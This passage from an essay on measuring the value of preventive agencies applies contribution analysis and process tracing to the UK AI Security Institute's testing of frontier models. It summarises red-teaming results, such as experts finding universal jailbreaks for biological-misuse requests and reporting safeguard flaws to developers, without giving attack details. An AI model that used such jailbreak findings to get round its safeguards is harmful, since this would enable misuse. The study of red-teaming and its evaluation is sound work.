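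The overlap also suggests that the developer would have found about 60% of the institute's flaws anyway. This estimate holds only if the developer finishes its search before it sees the institute's list. Easy flaws are more likely to turn up on both lists, so the method tends to underestimate how many hard ones remain. The 60% figure also doesn't apply to flaws that are unusually hard to find. Still, it is measured, whereas most estimates of what a developer would have done are guesses.

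None of this works for a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Defense Department faced that problem with its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. At first the programme helped former Soviet states dismantle their weapons, and it could report how many missiles it had destroyed. Such counts became less useful once it turned to helping countries run safer laboratories and detect disease outbreaks. In 2012 a US National Academies committee reviewed the programme's metrics. Its advice included stating the programme's goals clearly, working with partner countries on how to measure progress towards them, and getting independent evaluations of the capabilities the programme had built.

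An exercise is one way to do the last of these. If a health ministry takes three weeks to notice a simulated outbreak, and a year later takes four days, it has clearly improved, and nobody has to wait for a real outbreak to find out. AISI's repeated attacks on the same safeguard are also exercises, and the growing effort they require is a similar sign of improvement. Neither result shows how likely a real outbreak or attack is. An agency has to ask experts about that, as the US Coast Guard does to estimate how much risk it removes.

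### Comparing more prevention with less

Another approach is to compare places or periods that had different amounts of prevention, as Healy and Malhotra did with American counties. Such comparisons can mislead, usually because governments spend most on prevention where the threat is greatest. A river town with a large flood authority may still flood more often than a hill town with none, and a careless analyst would blame the authority.

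An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing changes. Suppose yearly flood damage in the river town falls from £10 million to £6 million after it builds levees, while damage in a similar river town without new levees falls from £8 million to £7 million. The smaller fall in the second town suggests that drier weather accounts for £1 million of the fall in the first, so the evaluator credits the levees with about £3 million. This estimate is sound only if damage in the two towns was following the same trend beforehand and the levees did not affect the second town, for example by pushing water downstream.

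The year 2000 computer problem is a case in which prevention in one place affected another. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that the programs would read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that the US government and American companies spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less, as did many small firms everywhere, yet very little went wrong in any of them.

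On a sceptical reading, most of the spending was wasted. If unrepaired systems got through the new year with minor faults, the repaired ones would have done so without the repairs, and it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. An evaluator would normally want this comparison between repaired and unrepaired systems, and its result counted against prevention.

The other reading is that the unprepared countries got much of their protection from the prepared ones, so comparing the two groups does not compare unrepaired systems with repaired ones. Both groups ran a lot of the same commercial software, and suppliers who had corrected it for American customers sent the corrections to everyone. Latecomers could copy methods that others had paid to develop. Some of the unprepared countries also relied less on computers, so an equally bad fault would have done less damage there.

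I think the second reading is right about large shared systems, and the first is probably right about many small firms, which could have managed without a working invoice program for a day. Better evidence than the comparison was available at the time. Engineers could set the clock to January 2000 on an unrepaired copy of a program and watch what happened, which is about as close as anyone gets to observing a counterfactual. These tests showed that many of the faults were real. They could not show that repairing a fault in advance was cheaper than repairing it afterwards, and the sceptics' case is strongest on that question.

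AI safeguards resemble the shared software, since a fix reaches users in every country. Comparing misuse in Britain with misuse in countries that have no safety institute would therefore show little difference, even if AISI's work were extremely valuable. A better comparison is between models that an institute tested and models that it didn't.

### Seventeen days without access

In autumn 2026 events seemed to provide such a comparison. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* states that a British official confirmed the report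 to Bloomberg. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, an account carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. A US official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which suggests that the policy started before anyone reported it.

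Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is the only model confirmed to have been affected, and it is hard to tell whether others were. Mythos 5.1 was released on 1 September, more than three weeks before the report. It was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release tests excluded AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mint treats this as Anthropic complying with the White House. Anthropic said the reason was that no organisation outside the US had access to the model, and AISI repeated this in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

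Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, is a doubtful case. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time within a month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers and doesn't mention AISI, but the list may not be complete.

It is also unclear when the interruption ended. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

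Suppose that no serious AI-assisted attack took place during the 17 days. A critic might say that AISI's testing therefore makes no difference. To see how weak this argument is, suppose that going without AISI's tests adds a 5% yearly chance of a serious attack, the same invented figure as for the open flaw earlier. Over 17 days that comes to

0.05 × 17/365 ≈ 0.0023,

or 0.23%. An attack-free gap would have a probability of 99.77% if AISI's tests mattered that much, compared with 100% if they did nothing and there was no other risk. The likelihood ratio is 1.002 in the critic's favour, which is almost no evidence at all. Using the 40 days from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the reversal raises it only to about 1.006.

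Even those figures make the comparison look stronger than it is, because much of AISI's influence would have continued during the gap. Developers didn't remove the safeguards AISI had helped them strengthen. Harm from a missed flaw might also come long after testing had resumed, and outsiders would not necessarily hear about it.

The one confirmed model, Mythos 5.1, was unusual. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone could use, but with looser safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, so most criminals could not have exploited a flaw in it. AISI could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer once it was on sale.

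Other testers also kept working. METR, an American research organisation, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. It focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, so its work did not replace AISI's attacks on biological safeguards. The White House also wanted US agencies to review new models. The interruption can therefore be used to compare AISI's testing with a different mix of testers, but not with an absence of government testing.

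It does support a narrower conclusion. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, so AISI cannot claim that developers wait for its approval, at least for models with restricted access. AISI could learn more by testing the withheld models now that it has access. If it found a serious flaw in Mythos 5.1 that had been there on 1 September, it would know that Anthropic and every other tester had either missed the flaw for at least 40 days or known about it and left it open. Anthropic's records could show which. A handful of such flaws would be better evidence of what AISI adds than any number of weeks without an incident.

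## Building the case with contribution analysis

An agency that wants credit for a result usually has some test records, a few dated reports and perhaps a statement from a company it helped, but rarely a comparison group. Contribution analysis is a way to work out how strong a claim such evidence can support. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who at first worked with the federal auditor-general, introduced the method in 1999. The journal article *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2001) then set out its steps.

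Mayne originally wanted to help managers build a credible account of their results from figures they already collected. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) describes how he later presented the method as an alternative to experiments for programmes so entangled with their surroundings that nobody could isolate their effect.

### Six steps and when to stop

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, an online guide for evaluators, explains what each of Mayne's six steps should produce.

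| Step | What the evaluator has at the end |
|---|---|
| 1. Set out the question | A specific question about cause and effect, the confidence that the decision requires, and a list of other likely influences |
| 2. Develop a theory of change | The chain from activity to result, with its assumptions and risks, and a note of which links people dispute |
| 3. Gather existing evidence | What records and earlier studies show about each link and each other influence |
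| 4. Assemble the story | A first written account of the contribution, with its weak links marked |
| 5. Seek more evidence | New interviews, data or tests aimed at the weak links |
| 6. Revise the story | A stronger account, or a reason to return to step 2 or step 4 |

Sometimes the evaluator should stop at step 1. If a programme is so small, or the problem so large, that an important contribution isn't plausible, the other five steps may not be worth paying for. Otherwise the evaluator can stop when the claim meets four conditions:

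1. The theory of change is plausible, and a range of the people involved accept it.
2. The agency carried out the activities in the theory.
3. The expected results followed, link by link, and no evidence has disproved the theory.
4. The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either shown that they mattered little or acknowledged the part they played.

A claim that meets all four conditions can still be wrong, because contribution analysis aims only for an account that a reasonable person would probably accept. For a preventive agency, the fourth condition is usually the hardest to meet, since other bodies can nearly always claim part of the same success.

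### Causes that work in packages

Mayne's method looks for contributory causes, an idea Mayne took from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. A contributory cause is a necessary part of a package of causes that is together sufficient for the result. For example, a cigarette dropped on dry grass on a windy day starts a fire. The cigarette could not have started a fire on wet grass, and the dry grass and wind would not have started one without the cigarette. The cigarette is a contributory cause even though a different package, such as one involving lightning, could also have started a fire.

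The idea is harder to apply to prevention, where the result is that something doesn't happen. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that a capable attacker tries to exploit a flaw in an AI model, and a 20% chance that the developer's monitoring would miss the attempt (invented figures). Closing the flaw prevents an attack in 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of years. In the other 98%, nobody would have tried or the monitoring would have caught the attempt. But closing the flaw is enough by itself to rule out an attack through it. By the definition above, closing it therefore helped to cause the absence of an attack in every year, including the years in which nobody tried.

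An evaluator could tighten the definition to give credit only for years in which nothing else would have stopped the attack. That would produce the correct figure of 2%, but the evaluator could identify those years only by knowing whether someone would have attacked, and there is no record of that.

The definition works much better for events that happened. When a developer strengthens a safeguard, for example, both the change and its possible causes have dates. An institute should therefore make its contribution claim about that change, and use other methods to estimate how much harm the change prevents.

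Even then, the definition does not account for pre-emption. An institute's report can be a necessary part of the package that produced a fix even if the developer would have found the flaw a day later. Mayne wrote in 2011 that his method "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument". *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg 2023) traces how his view changed on whether the method could and should address counterfactual questions. To turn a finished contribution analysis into an estimate of risk reduction, an evaluator still has to estimate what would have happened without the agency's work.

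### Testing AISI's claim about safeguards

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the AI Security Institute (AISI) contains the best-known figure on the institute's safeguard work. It compares tests of two leading models released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Against Model A, the expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known trick, which succeeded 98% of the time. Against Model B, the expert needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to develop a new and complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

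Mayne's six steps lead to a much smaller claim about AISI's testing than that it made misuse safeguards 40 times harder to defeat.

At step 1, "misuse safeguards" is too broad. One model in the report withstood five hours of attempts to find a biological jailbreak, but AISI found one for another type of request in only 10 minutes. An open-weight model took about 20 minutes to jailbreak. A better question is whether AISI's attacks and reports helped to make biological safeguards on leading closed models harder to defeat between November 2023, when AISI began testing, and December 2025. A contribution is plausible even though AISI is small compared with the developers, because a large engineering team can learn where to look from a single report. The Treasury would need more confidence in the answer to set AISI's budget than AISI's managers would to choose their next test.

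Step 2 is the theory of change. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group recommends explaining how the change happened before working out how the agency contributed to it. In this case, developers trained their models to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added systems that monitor conversations as they happen, and put more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. AISI could have helped directly by reporting flaws, and indirectly if developers prepared more carefully because they knew government experts would attack their models.

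*Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) suggests finding the assumptions in such a theory with a model from behavioural research, in which people change what they do only if they have the capability, the motivation and the opportunity. A report from AISI adds to engineers' capability by giving them knowledge they lacked. The prospect of a bad result may add to their motivation. AISI can do less about opportunity, because the developer decides how much time the engineers have before release.

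In step 3, the evaluator sorts the existing evidence. Nielsen and Lemire recommend a table that lists the evidence for and against each link, and its strength. For AISI's claim, the table might look like this.

| Link or rival explanation | Evidence | Effect on the claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI attacked the safeguards and reported flaws | OpenAI's account of more than a dozen detailed reports | Supports it | Strong |
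| Developers strengthened safeguards in response | OpenAI's account of repeated attacks and fixes | Supports it for one developer | Medium |
| Safeguards became harder to defeat | 10 minutes against more than seven hours | Supports it for one pair of models | Medium |
| Rival: more capable models resist attacks better | Almost no correlation between capability and resistance | Weakens the rival | Medium |
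| Rival: developers' own research did it | New training methods and monitoring systems | Weakens the claim | Strong |

Step 4 is to write a first version of the story and look for weaknesses in it. Here, the story is that AISI tested the safeguards, told developers what was wrong, saw them make changes and then found the safeguards harder to defeat. The evidence for this is good in OpenAI's case. But the published comparison doesn't connect the strength of Model B to anything AISI did, and that strength has several other possible explanations.

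One rival explanation is that more capable models are naturally harder to trick. The AI Security Institute tested this with data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. This result makes the explanation unlikely, although the competition covered many types of request and so wasn't a direct test of biological safeguards.

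Developers' own research is a much stronger rival explanation. AISI's own staff observe that the progress followed new safeguards at several companies, and they think the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on the effort a company puts into it. Ton and colleagues mention a simple test, which is to discard an explanation if the change came before its supposed cause. OpenAI published its new training method in 2024, and Anthropic published its monitoring system in 2025. Both came after AISI began testing, so the dates don't rule out AISI's influence, but they don't show that it had any.

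Commercial pressure could have produced the same pattern. A company whose model helped with a biological attack would suffer enormously, and few customers would miss the answers it blocks. AISI's staff note that misuse may be easier to block without getting in ordinary users' way when similar requests have few legitimate uses. That might explain why developers defend against biological misuse better than most other kinds, but so might AISI's focus on national security, so the pattern isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

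Other testers may also deserve some of the credit, since they spent more than 5,000 hours working on OpenAI's biological safeguards and could have found many of the same flaws.

The choice of models may also account for part of the 40-fold difference. In another comparison in the report, AISI needed 30 minutes to find a biological jailbreak for one recent model and five hours for another company's, a tenfold gap with hardly any time for progress between the two. The report labels the models in the 40-fold comparison A and B without naming their developers. If the developers were different and the gap between them was also tenfold, only a fourfold improvement would be left for everything that happened in the six months.

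Luck can also produce a large gap when someone picks one pair out of many. Suppose every model was equally hard to break, and an expert was equally likely to succeed at any moment. Then the chance that a given later model would take at least 42 times as long to break as a given earlier one is 1 in 43. AISI has studied more than 30 systems, and 30 systems make 435 pairs, so about ten pairs would show such a gap by luck alone. Luck is still a poor explanation for this pair, because a publicly known trick defeated Model A while Model B required a new attack. AISI's experts also had six more months of practice by the second test, which should have made them faster. The safeguard on Model B was almost certainly stronger, but this one pair doesn't establish that 40-fold is the typical rate of improvement.

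Step 5 is to look for evidence that could separate AISI's contribution from rival explanations. AISI could start by publishing the time its experts needed for every biological jailbreak, in date order and grouped by developer. If the times rise steadily within each company, the choice of pair matters little. In 2026, AISI's team needed six hours to get hacking advice from ChatGPT. This suggests that strong safeguards may have spread beyond biology, but a hacking test can't extend a biological comparison.

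Attacks that worked on an older model would provide a more direct test. Suppose AISI reported ten types of attack to a developer, and the developer's next model resists eight of them. Testers later discover ten other types that also worked on the old model but that nobody had reported, and the new model resists five. General improvement would explain about five of the eight, and AISI's reports would explain about three. The two sets of attacks would need to be equally hard to resist. AISI and the developers could run this test without waiting for anyone to misuse a model.

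At step 6, the evidence so far supports the claim that AISI's attacks and reports helped OpenAI make its safeguards against biological misuse harder to defeat. That claim meets all four conditions, provided the evaluator acknowledges OpenAI's own work and the other testers. The broader claim that AISI strengthened biological safeguards across the leading developers meets only the first two conditions. An evaluator who wanted to defend it would have to return to step 4 with the new evidence.

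### What evaluators do in practice

Few evaluators seem to carry out contribution analysis as Mayne described it. *Tools and Tips* (2021), a briefing from the evaluation consultancy Itad, reports that Itad's staff had not been able to complete all the steps or take them in order. When they asked the audience at an evaluation conference whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand. Itad's staff often prefer to say that their work "draws on contribution analysis".

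Contribution analysis takes substantial resources. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced practitioners, Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, who could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions in any one study. An AI safety institute would therefore do better to examine two or three important claims thoroughly than to give a thin account of everything it does.

Nielsen and Lemire reviewed 53 publications on contribution analysis, 20 of them by Mayne. Most of the case studies they list found the method useful, but the people reporting this had usually chosen the method themselves. One exception, a study of UNESCO prizes, concluded that the method had not yet matured into a rigorous way to evaluate impact. Nielsen and Lemire also cite another evaluator's suspicion that some studies are contribution analysis in name only. Their search covered only specialist evaluation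 journals, so practice in fields such as public health may be better or worse. They propose a set of quality standards, one of which is that evaluators should explain why they tested some links and not others.

The World Bank group found similar problems in an internal assessment, which concluded that its evaluators underused the method or applied it inconsistently. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, published in March 2026, is an attempt to fix this. It describes good work at each step but leaves evaluators free to adapt and repeat the steps. Readers who see "contribution analysis" in an agency's annual report should therefore check which rival explanations, if any, the evaluator examined.

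### A story that always fits

A serious objection to the method is that it confirms whatever story it starts from. The agency often pays for the evaluation and helps to write the theory of change. The evaluator collects evidence for each link and changes the theory where the evidence doesn't fit. If the evaluator may do this after every finding, the theory will always fit the findings. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group openly says that its evaluators move back and forth between evidence, theory and alternative explanations until the theory has become an "explanation of change", rather than testing the first theory as a hypothesis.

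Mayne's fourth condition should prevent this, and he firmly rejected the charge that his theories of change rested only on the opinions of the people involved. But the condition is weaker in practice. Ton and colleagues admit that evaluators often can't spend as much time on each rival explanation as on the programme itself. If an evaluator interviews thirty people about AISI's work and two about commercial pressure, commercial pressure will probably look less important than it was.

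Changing a theory is often right, and the claim about AISI became more credible as it got narrower. But it is a mistake to use the same evidence both to change a theory and to confirm it. If an evaluator narrows the claim to biological misuse because AISI's results were best there, those results can't also count as a successful test of the narrower claim. The next round of biological tests would be a fair test of that claim.

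The evaluator should also write down beforehand what result would refute the claim. AISI's claim would fail if new models resisted the attacks it reported no better than equally difficult attacks that nobody reported. Process tracing makes such tests stricter by grading each piece of evidence on how well it distinguishes the claim from rival explanations.

Independent criticism helps too. Delahais and Toulemonde examined whether two forestry research centres had improved forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. They identified five ways the research could have had an effect and tested them with 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. Several researchers checked the first case study, and another reviewer looked for weak points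 in the key findings. For a claim about AISI, a good reviewer might be someone from a private testing firm, who would have an incentive to point out if the firm had found the same flaws.

### How large a contribution

Officials who fund an agency usually want to know how much it contributed, but according to BetterEvaluation, contribution analysis can't answer that question in numbers. Ton and colleagues, including Mayne, looked for ways around this limitation. Their example is CDC, the British government's development finance institution, which tries to attract private investment to poorer countries. If an investment goes ahead only because CDC and a partner both support it, each can argue that it deserves credit for all of the money, since the investment needed its support. One could also argue that neither deserves any credit, since neither would have achieved anything alone. If both claim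 the full amount, a ministry that adds up their claims will count the same money twice.

Their simplest proposal is to rank the contributors. For biological safeguards, developers' own work would probably come first, while the order of AISI and the other testers is unclear. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, points out that a ranking depends on what "importance" means. AISI would rank far below the developers by money spent, but it might rank much higher by the size of the obstacle it removed, for instance when a developer's engineers did not know a flaw existed.

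Another proposal is for evaluators to state how confident they are that the agency contributed, and to update that figure as evidence arrives. This figure doesn't usually measure the size of the contribution, because someone can be 95% sure that AISI contributed and also think its contribution was tiny. But it can indicate the size of an agency's total contribution when the agency makes many similar decisions. If an institute sends developers 100 reports, and each has a 60% chance of leading to a lasting fix that would not otherwise have happened, the institute can expect to be responsible for about 60 such fixes.

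The most ambitious proposal is to combine several studies and estimate a range. Ton and two other evaluators did this for a programme that supported private businesses in Ethiopia. They surveyed firms and compared the profits of those with and without support, allowing for differences such as region and type of product. For a separate estimate, they asked supported firms how much their business had changed and how much the programme had influenced the change. They then used case studies to examine whether suppliers would have improved their services anyway, and found that the programme had helped only in some sectors. Finally, they put low and high estimates for those sectors into a model of the Ethiopian economy to get a range for the number of jobs created.

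AISI could produce a range in a similar way. In an invented example, developers that work with AISI make their safeguards six times slower to defeat over a year, and developers that don't work with it make theirs three times slower. AISI's work would then account for at most a doubling if, as seems likely, developers that invite government testers already care more about safety. The true figure could be higher if the other developers also learned from AISI's published research.

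For the low end of the range, a developer could make a test copy of its system, switch off the fixes that followed AISI's reports, and ask a fresh team to attack both versions. If the team needs six hours to defeat the full version and five to defeat the stripped version, the fixes made the safeguard take 1.2 times as long to defeat. This estimate leaves out any extra care developers took because they expected AISI's tests. It also counts fixes the developer would have made anyway, so it measures AISI's contribution to the current safeguard and may overstate the difference AISI made.

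Ton and colleagues accept that no such estimate is possible when the contributors can only succeed together. AISI can't fix a model itself, and a developer can't fix a flaw nobody has found. If AISI's report was the only way to learn of a flaw, an experiment could show how much the fix was worth, but splitting that value between AISI and the developer would require an agreed rule.

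## Testing one causal chain with process tracing

Contribution analysis requires an evaluator to examine rival explanations, but it gives no rule for how much a particular finding should count against them. Process tracing, a method for explaining a single case, provides one. Political scientists used it for decades before evaluators adopted it. The evaluator works out what evidence there should be if each explanation were true, then looks for it.

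Bennett's *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* compares the method to detective work. Just as a detective can reason forward from a suspect or backward from the crime, an evaluator can follow an agency's report forward or work backward from a result to what came just before it. At each step, Bennett would ask who should have told whom what, and when, if the account is true.

In the invented case of the safeguard flaw, the claim is that the institute's report led the developer to fix the flaw. The rival explanation is that the developer had already started the fix when the report arrived. If the report led to the fix, the engineers' ticket (the entry for the job in their work-tracking system) will probably mention the report. If the fix was already under way, there should be a ticket or a half-finished change to the software that predates the report.

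A receipt for the report would fit the claim and the rival explanation equally well, because the developer would have sent one in either case.

### Four kinds of test

An evaluator can calculate one likelihood ratio for finding a piece of evidence and another for looking and not finding it. Suppose the ticket has a 70% chance of citing the report if the report led to the fix, and a 5% chance if the fix was already under way. Finding the citation gives a ratio of 0.70/0.05, or 14. Finding a ticket without it gives 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32.

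Process tracers sort evidence into four tests, which differ in these two ratios. A straw in the wind has both ratios fairly close to 1, so it shifts the odds only a little. A hoop test has a ratio far below 1 when the evidence is absent, so failing it greatly weakens a claim, but passing doesn't help much. A smoking gun has a ratio far above 1 when the evidence is found, and its absence weakens the claim less. A doubly decisive test greatly strengthens a claim that passes and nearly rules out one that fails. The probabilities in the table are invented.

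| Test | Evidence | Chance if the report led to the fix | Chance if the fix was already under way | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The developer publicly thanks the institute | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| Hoop | The fix postdates the report | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | The ticket cites the report | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Doubly decisive | The developer's records contain no trace of the flaw before the report | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |

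Public thanks are weak evidence. As Befani and Mayne explain in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, people with a stake in a project would probably praise it whether or not it worked.

A fix that came before the report would fail the hoop test and almost rule out the claim. The claim could still be true if the institute had phoned the developer, say, a day before it sent anything in writing, so the table gives a 95% chance instead of 100%.

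*Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) describes smoking guns as evidence that someone who wants to confirm a claim would "love to see", and hoop tests as evidence they would "hate not to see". An institute that collects thank-you letters and mentions of its reports, but never asks when the engineers started work, is looking only for smoking guns.

### From even odds to 98%

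The earlier calculation with quiet years multiplied the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio. That is the odds form of Bayes' rule, which for a claim C, a rival R and evidence E is

P(C|E) / P(R|E) = P(C) / P(R) × P(E|C) / P(E|R),

where P(C|E) means the probability of C given E.

Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds and then finds that the fix postdates the report, the ticket cites the report and the developer has thanked the institute. The odds become

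1 × 0.95/0.40 × 0.70/0.05 × 0.80/0.60 ≈ 44.

Odds of 44 to 1 are a probability of about 98%.

If the developer opens its records and the ticket does not cite the report, the ratio for the ticket is 0.32 instead of 14, and the three ratios multiply to exactly 1. The evaluator then returns to even odds, although the dates are right and the developer has thanked the institute. Nearly the whole case therefore depends on one line in the ticket, so the evaluator should find out who wrote that line and when.

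The 5% figure for the ticket may also be too low. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, warns that evaluators who favour a claim tend to underestimate how often the same evidence would appear if the claim were false. Engineers might routinely attach outside reports to tickets for work they have already begun. If that happens 20% of the time, the odds in favour of the claim fall to 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. Keeping the 5% but starting from odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the claim gives the same result. With both changes, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1, or about 73%.

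Befani suggests using ranges when nobody can defend a single number. On her scale, "highly confident" that the evidence would not appear means a 5% to 15% chance that it would. Using that range for the ticket gives final odds between 15 to 1 and 44 to 1, or a probability of 94% to 98%. Anyone who disagrees can say which figure is wrong and offer evidence for a different one, which is much harder to do with a phrase like "the evidence strongly suggests".

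### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each account, and here they aren't. If the ticket cites the report, someone was almost certainly still working on the fix after the report arrived. The fix then came after the report under either account, so the date adds almost nothing to the ticket. Without the date, the odds are about 19 to 1. If the press office wrote its public thanks after reading the ticket, the thanks add nothing either, and the odds fall to 14 to 1, a probability of 93%.

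Overlap between pieces of evidence matters most when an evaluator has many weak ones. Befani gives an example in which each piece has a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. One piece raises a 50% belief only to 60%, but six independent pieces raise it to 92% and ten to more than 98%. An evaluator who interviews ten engineers might become too certain if all ten work on the same team and learned the story from the same ticket, because their accounts together are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

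Befani also points out that the overlap between interview accounts can depend on whether the claim is true. Staff who want an evaluator to believe a false claim have a reason to agree on their story beforehand, while staff who are telling the truth may not bother. Close agreement between interviews can therefore be weaker evidence for the claim than it seems.

The simplest way to handle overlapping evidence is to treat it as a single package. For each account, the evaluator estimates how likely the ticket, the date and the thanks would be to appear together if that account were true, and uses one ratio for all three. A more exact method is to estimate how likely each piece is given the pieces already found. Befani has found this mostly impractical in real evaluations, partly because people's estimates change when the evidence comes in a different order.

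### Missing and unavailable evidence

Evaluators of an AI safety institute may never see the developer's tickets, which is different from seeing a ticket that doesn't cite the report. If the developer would have kept its records closed under either explanation, the closed records have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the odds. The date and the thanks then give odds of 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 76%.

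An incomplete search falls between the two. Suppose the developer releases a random half of its tickets, and none of them cites the report. The chance of finding a citation in that half was 35% if the report led to the fix and 2.5% if it didn't. Finding none therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.975, or 0.67, which lowers the odds that the report led to the fix to 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%.

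| What the evaluator could see | Odds that the report led to the fix | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No tickets | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| Half the tickets, with no citation | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| All the tickets, with no citation | 1 to 1 | 50% |

An institute with a weak case has an incentive not to check the developer's records, because it would score better without them. It could remove this incentive by agreeing with developers before each test that an evaluator may see the relevant tickets afterwards. A developer's refusal would be weak evidence for the rival explanation. A developer that had known about a flaw for months without fixing it would have an extra reason to refuse, but companies keep most internal records private anyway.

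### Rivals nobody thought of

The 98% figure comes from comparing the claim with only one rival explanation. Bennett warns that leaving out a plausible explanation can distort how we interpret all the evidence, and the invented case shows how large that distortion can be.

Suppose a private testing firm may have reported the same flaw a week earlier. If its report led to the fix, the fix would probably still come after the institute's report (0.90), the ticket might cite both reports (0.30), and the developer might thank everyone who helped (0.60). If the three accounts start out equally likely and the evidence is independent, the probability that the institute's report led to the fix is 75%. The probability is 23% that the firm's report did, and 2% that the fix was already under way. The ticket's citation of the institute's report, a smoking gun against the explanation that the developer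 was already fixing the flaw, is only weak evidence against the explanation that another tester's report led to the fix.

Bennett suggests looking for rival explanations in the agency's own theory of change, other people's accounts, social science theories and a standard list of complications. One complication is that people behave differently when they know someone will test them. A developer might start searching for flaws because it knows the institute is coming. The institute would then have helped to cause a fix that was under way before its report arrived. An evaluator who tested only whether the report led to the fix would miss that contribution.

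Befani and Mayne recommend combining contribution analysis, which sets out the chain of steps and a list of rival explanations, with process tracing, which tests each step. They illustrate the combination with an imaginary teaching programme meant to improve girls' performance at school, and argue that it works better than either method alone. One advantage for an AI safety institute is that a smoking gun at one step can't be used to cover for a lack of evidence at another. A ticket that cites the report is excellent evidence that the report led to the fix, but it is no evidence that the fix stopped anyone from misusing the model.

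### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that CAISI and AISI had reported to them. Outsiders can't put reliable probabilities on most of this evidence, so the scale Befani proposes for such situations is more suitable. It runs from strong support for a claim, through possible support and contradictory evidence, to strong support for its opposite. A claim that passes all its hoop tests has strong support if there is at least one smoking gun, and only possible support if there is none.

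OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent within a day of CAISI's report. The claim that the report led to the fix passes the hoop test, because the fix came after the report, and the speed of the fix is arguably a smoking gun. If OpenAI had already been working on a fix and was equally likely to finish on any of 60 working days, the chance of finishing within a day of the report would be 1 in 60. If the report led to the fix, the chance of such a quick response might be 30%. These figures are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 18. On Befani's scale, that ratio strongly supports the claim, provided OpenAI's dates are right.

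That support doesn't extend to CAISI's reports in general, because OpenAI chose which example to publish. Suppose CAISI had sent 20 reports, and OpenAI had already been working on all 20 fixes. There would be a 29% chance that at least one fix landed within a day of its report by coincidence. If the reports had led to the fixes, at least one fix that fast would be almost certain, so the ratio is about 3.5 instead of 18. CAISI could solve this problem by publishing the date of every report and every fix, without describing the flaws.

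AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards involved a longer series of attacks, reports and changes. If AISI's reports led to the changes, most changes should have come soon after a report and blocked the attacks it described. If OpenAI was instead following its own plan, the changes should bear little relation to the reports. OpenAI's account is consistent with the first pattern, but it doesn't match each change to a report, so the claim has only possible support. This verdict is stricter than the one from contribution analysis because Mayne's conditions don't require a smoking gun.

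Anthropic also said that one attack the institutes developed led it to restructure its safeguards instead of simply blocking that attack. A restructuring could protect users against many attacks nobody has reported, so it may reduce risk far more than a quick fix. But its cause is harder to trace, because engineers may discuss a new design for months, and a striking attack can become the official reason for a change that some of them already wanted. A dated design document would help settle whether the attack prompted the change, but a company's statement about its own reasons is closer to straw-in-the-wind evidence.

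The two accounts are not quite independent either. Both companies were working with the same two institutes and published in the same month, so each may have known what the other planned to write.

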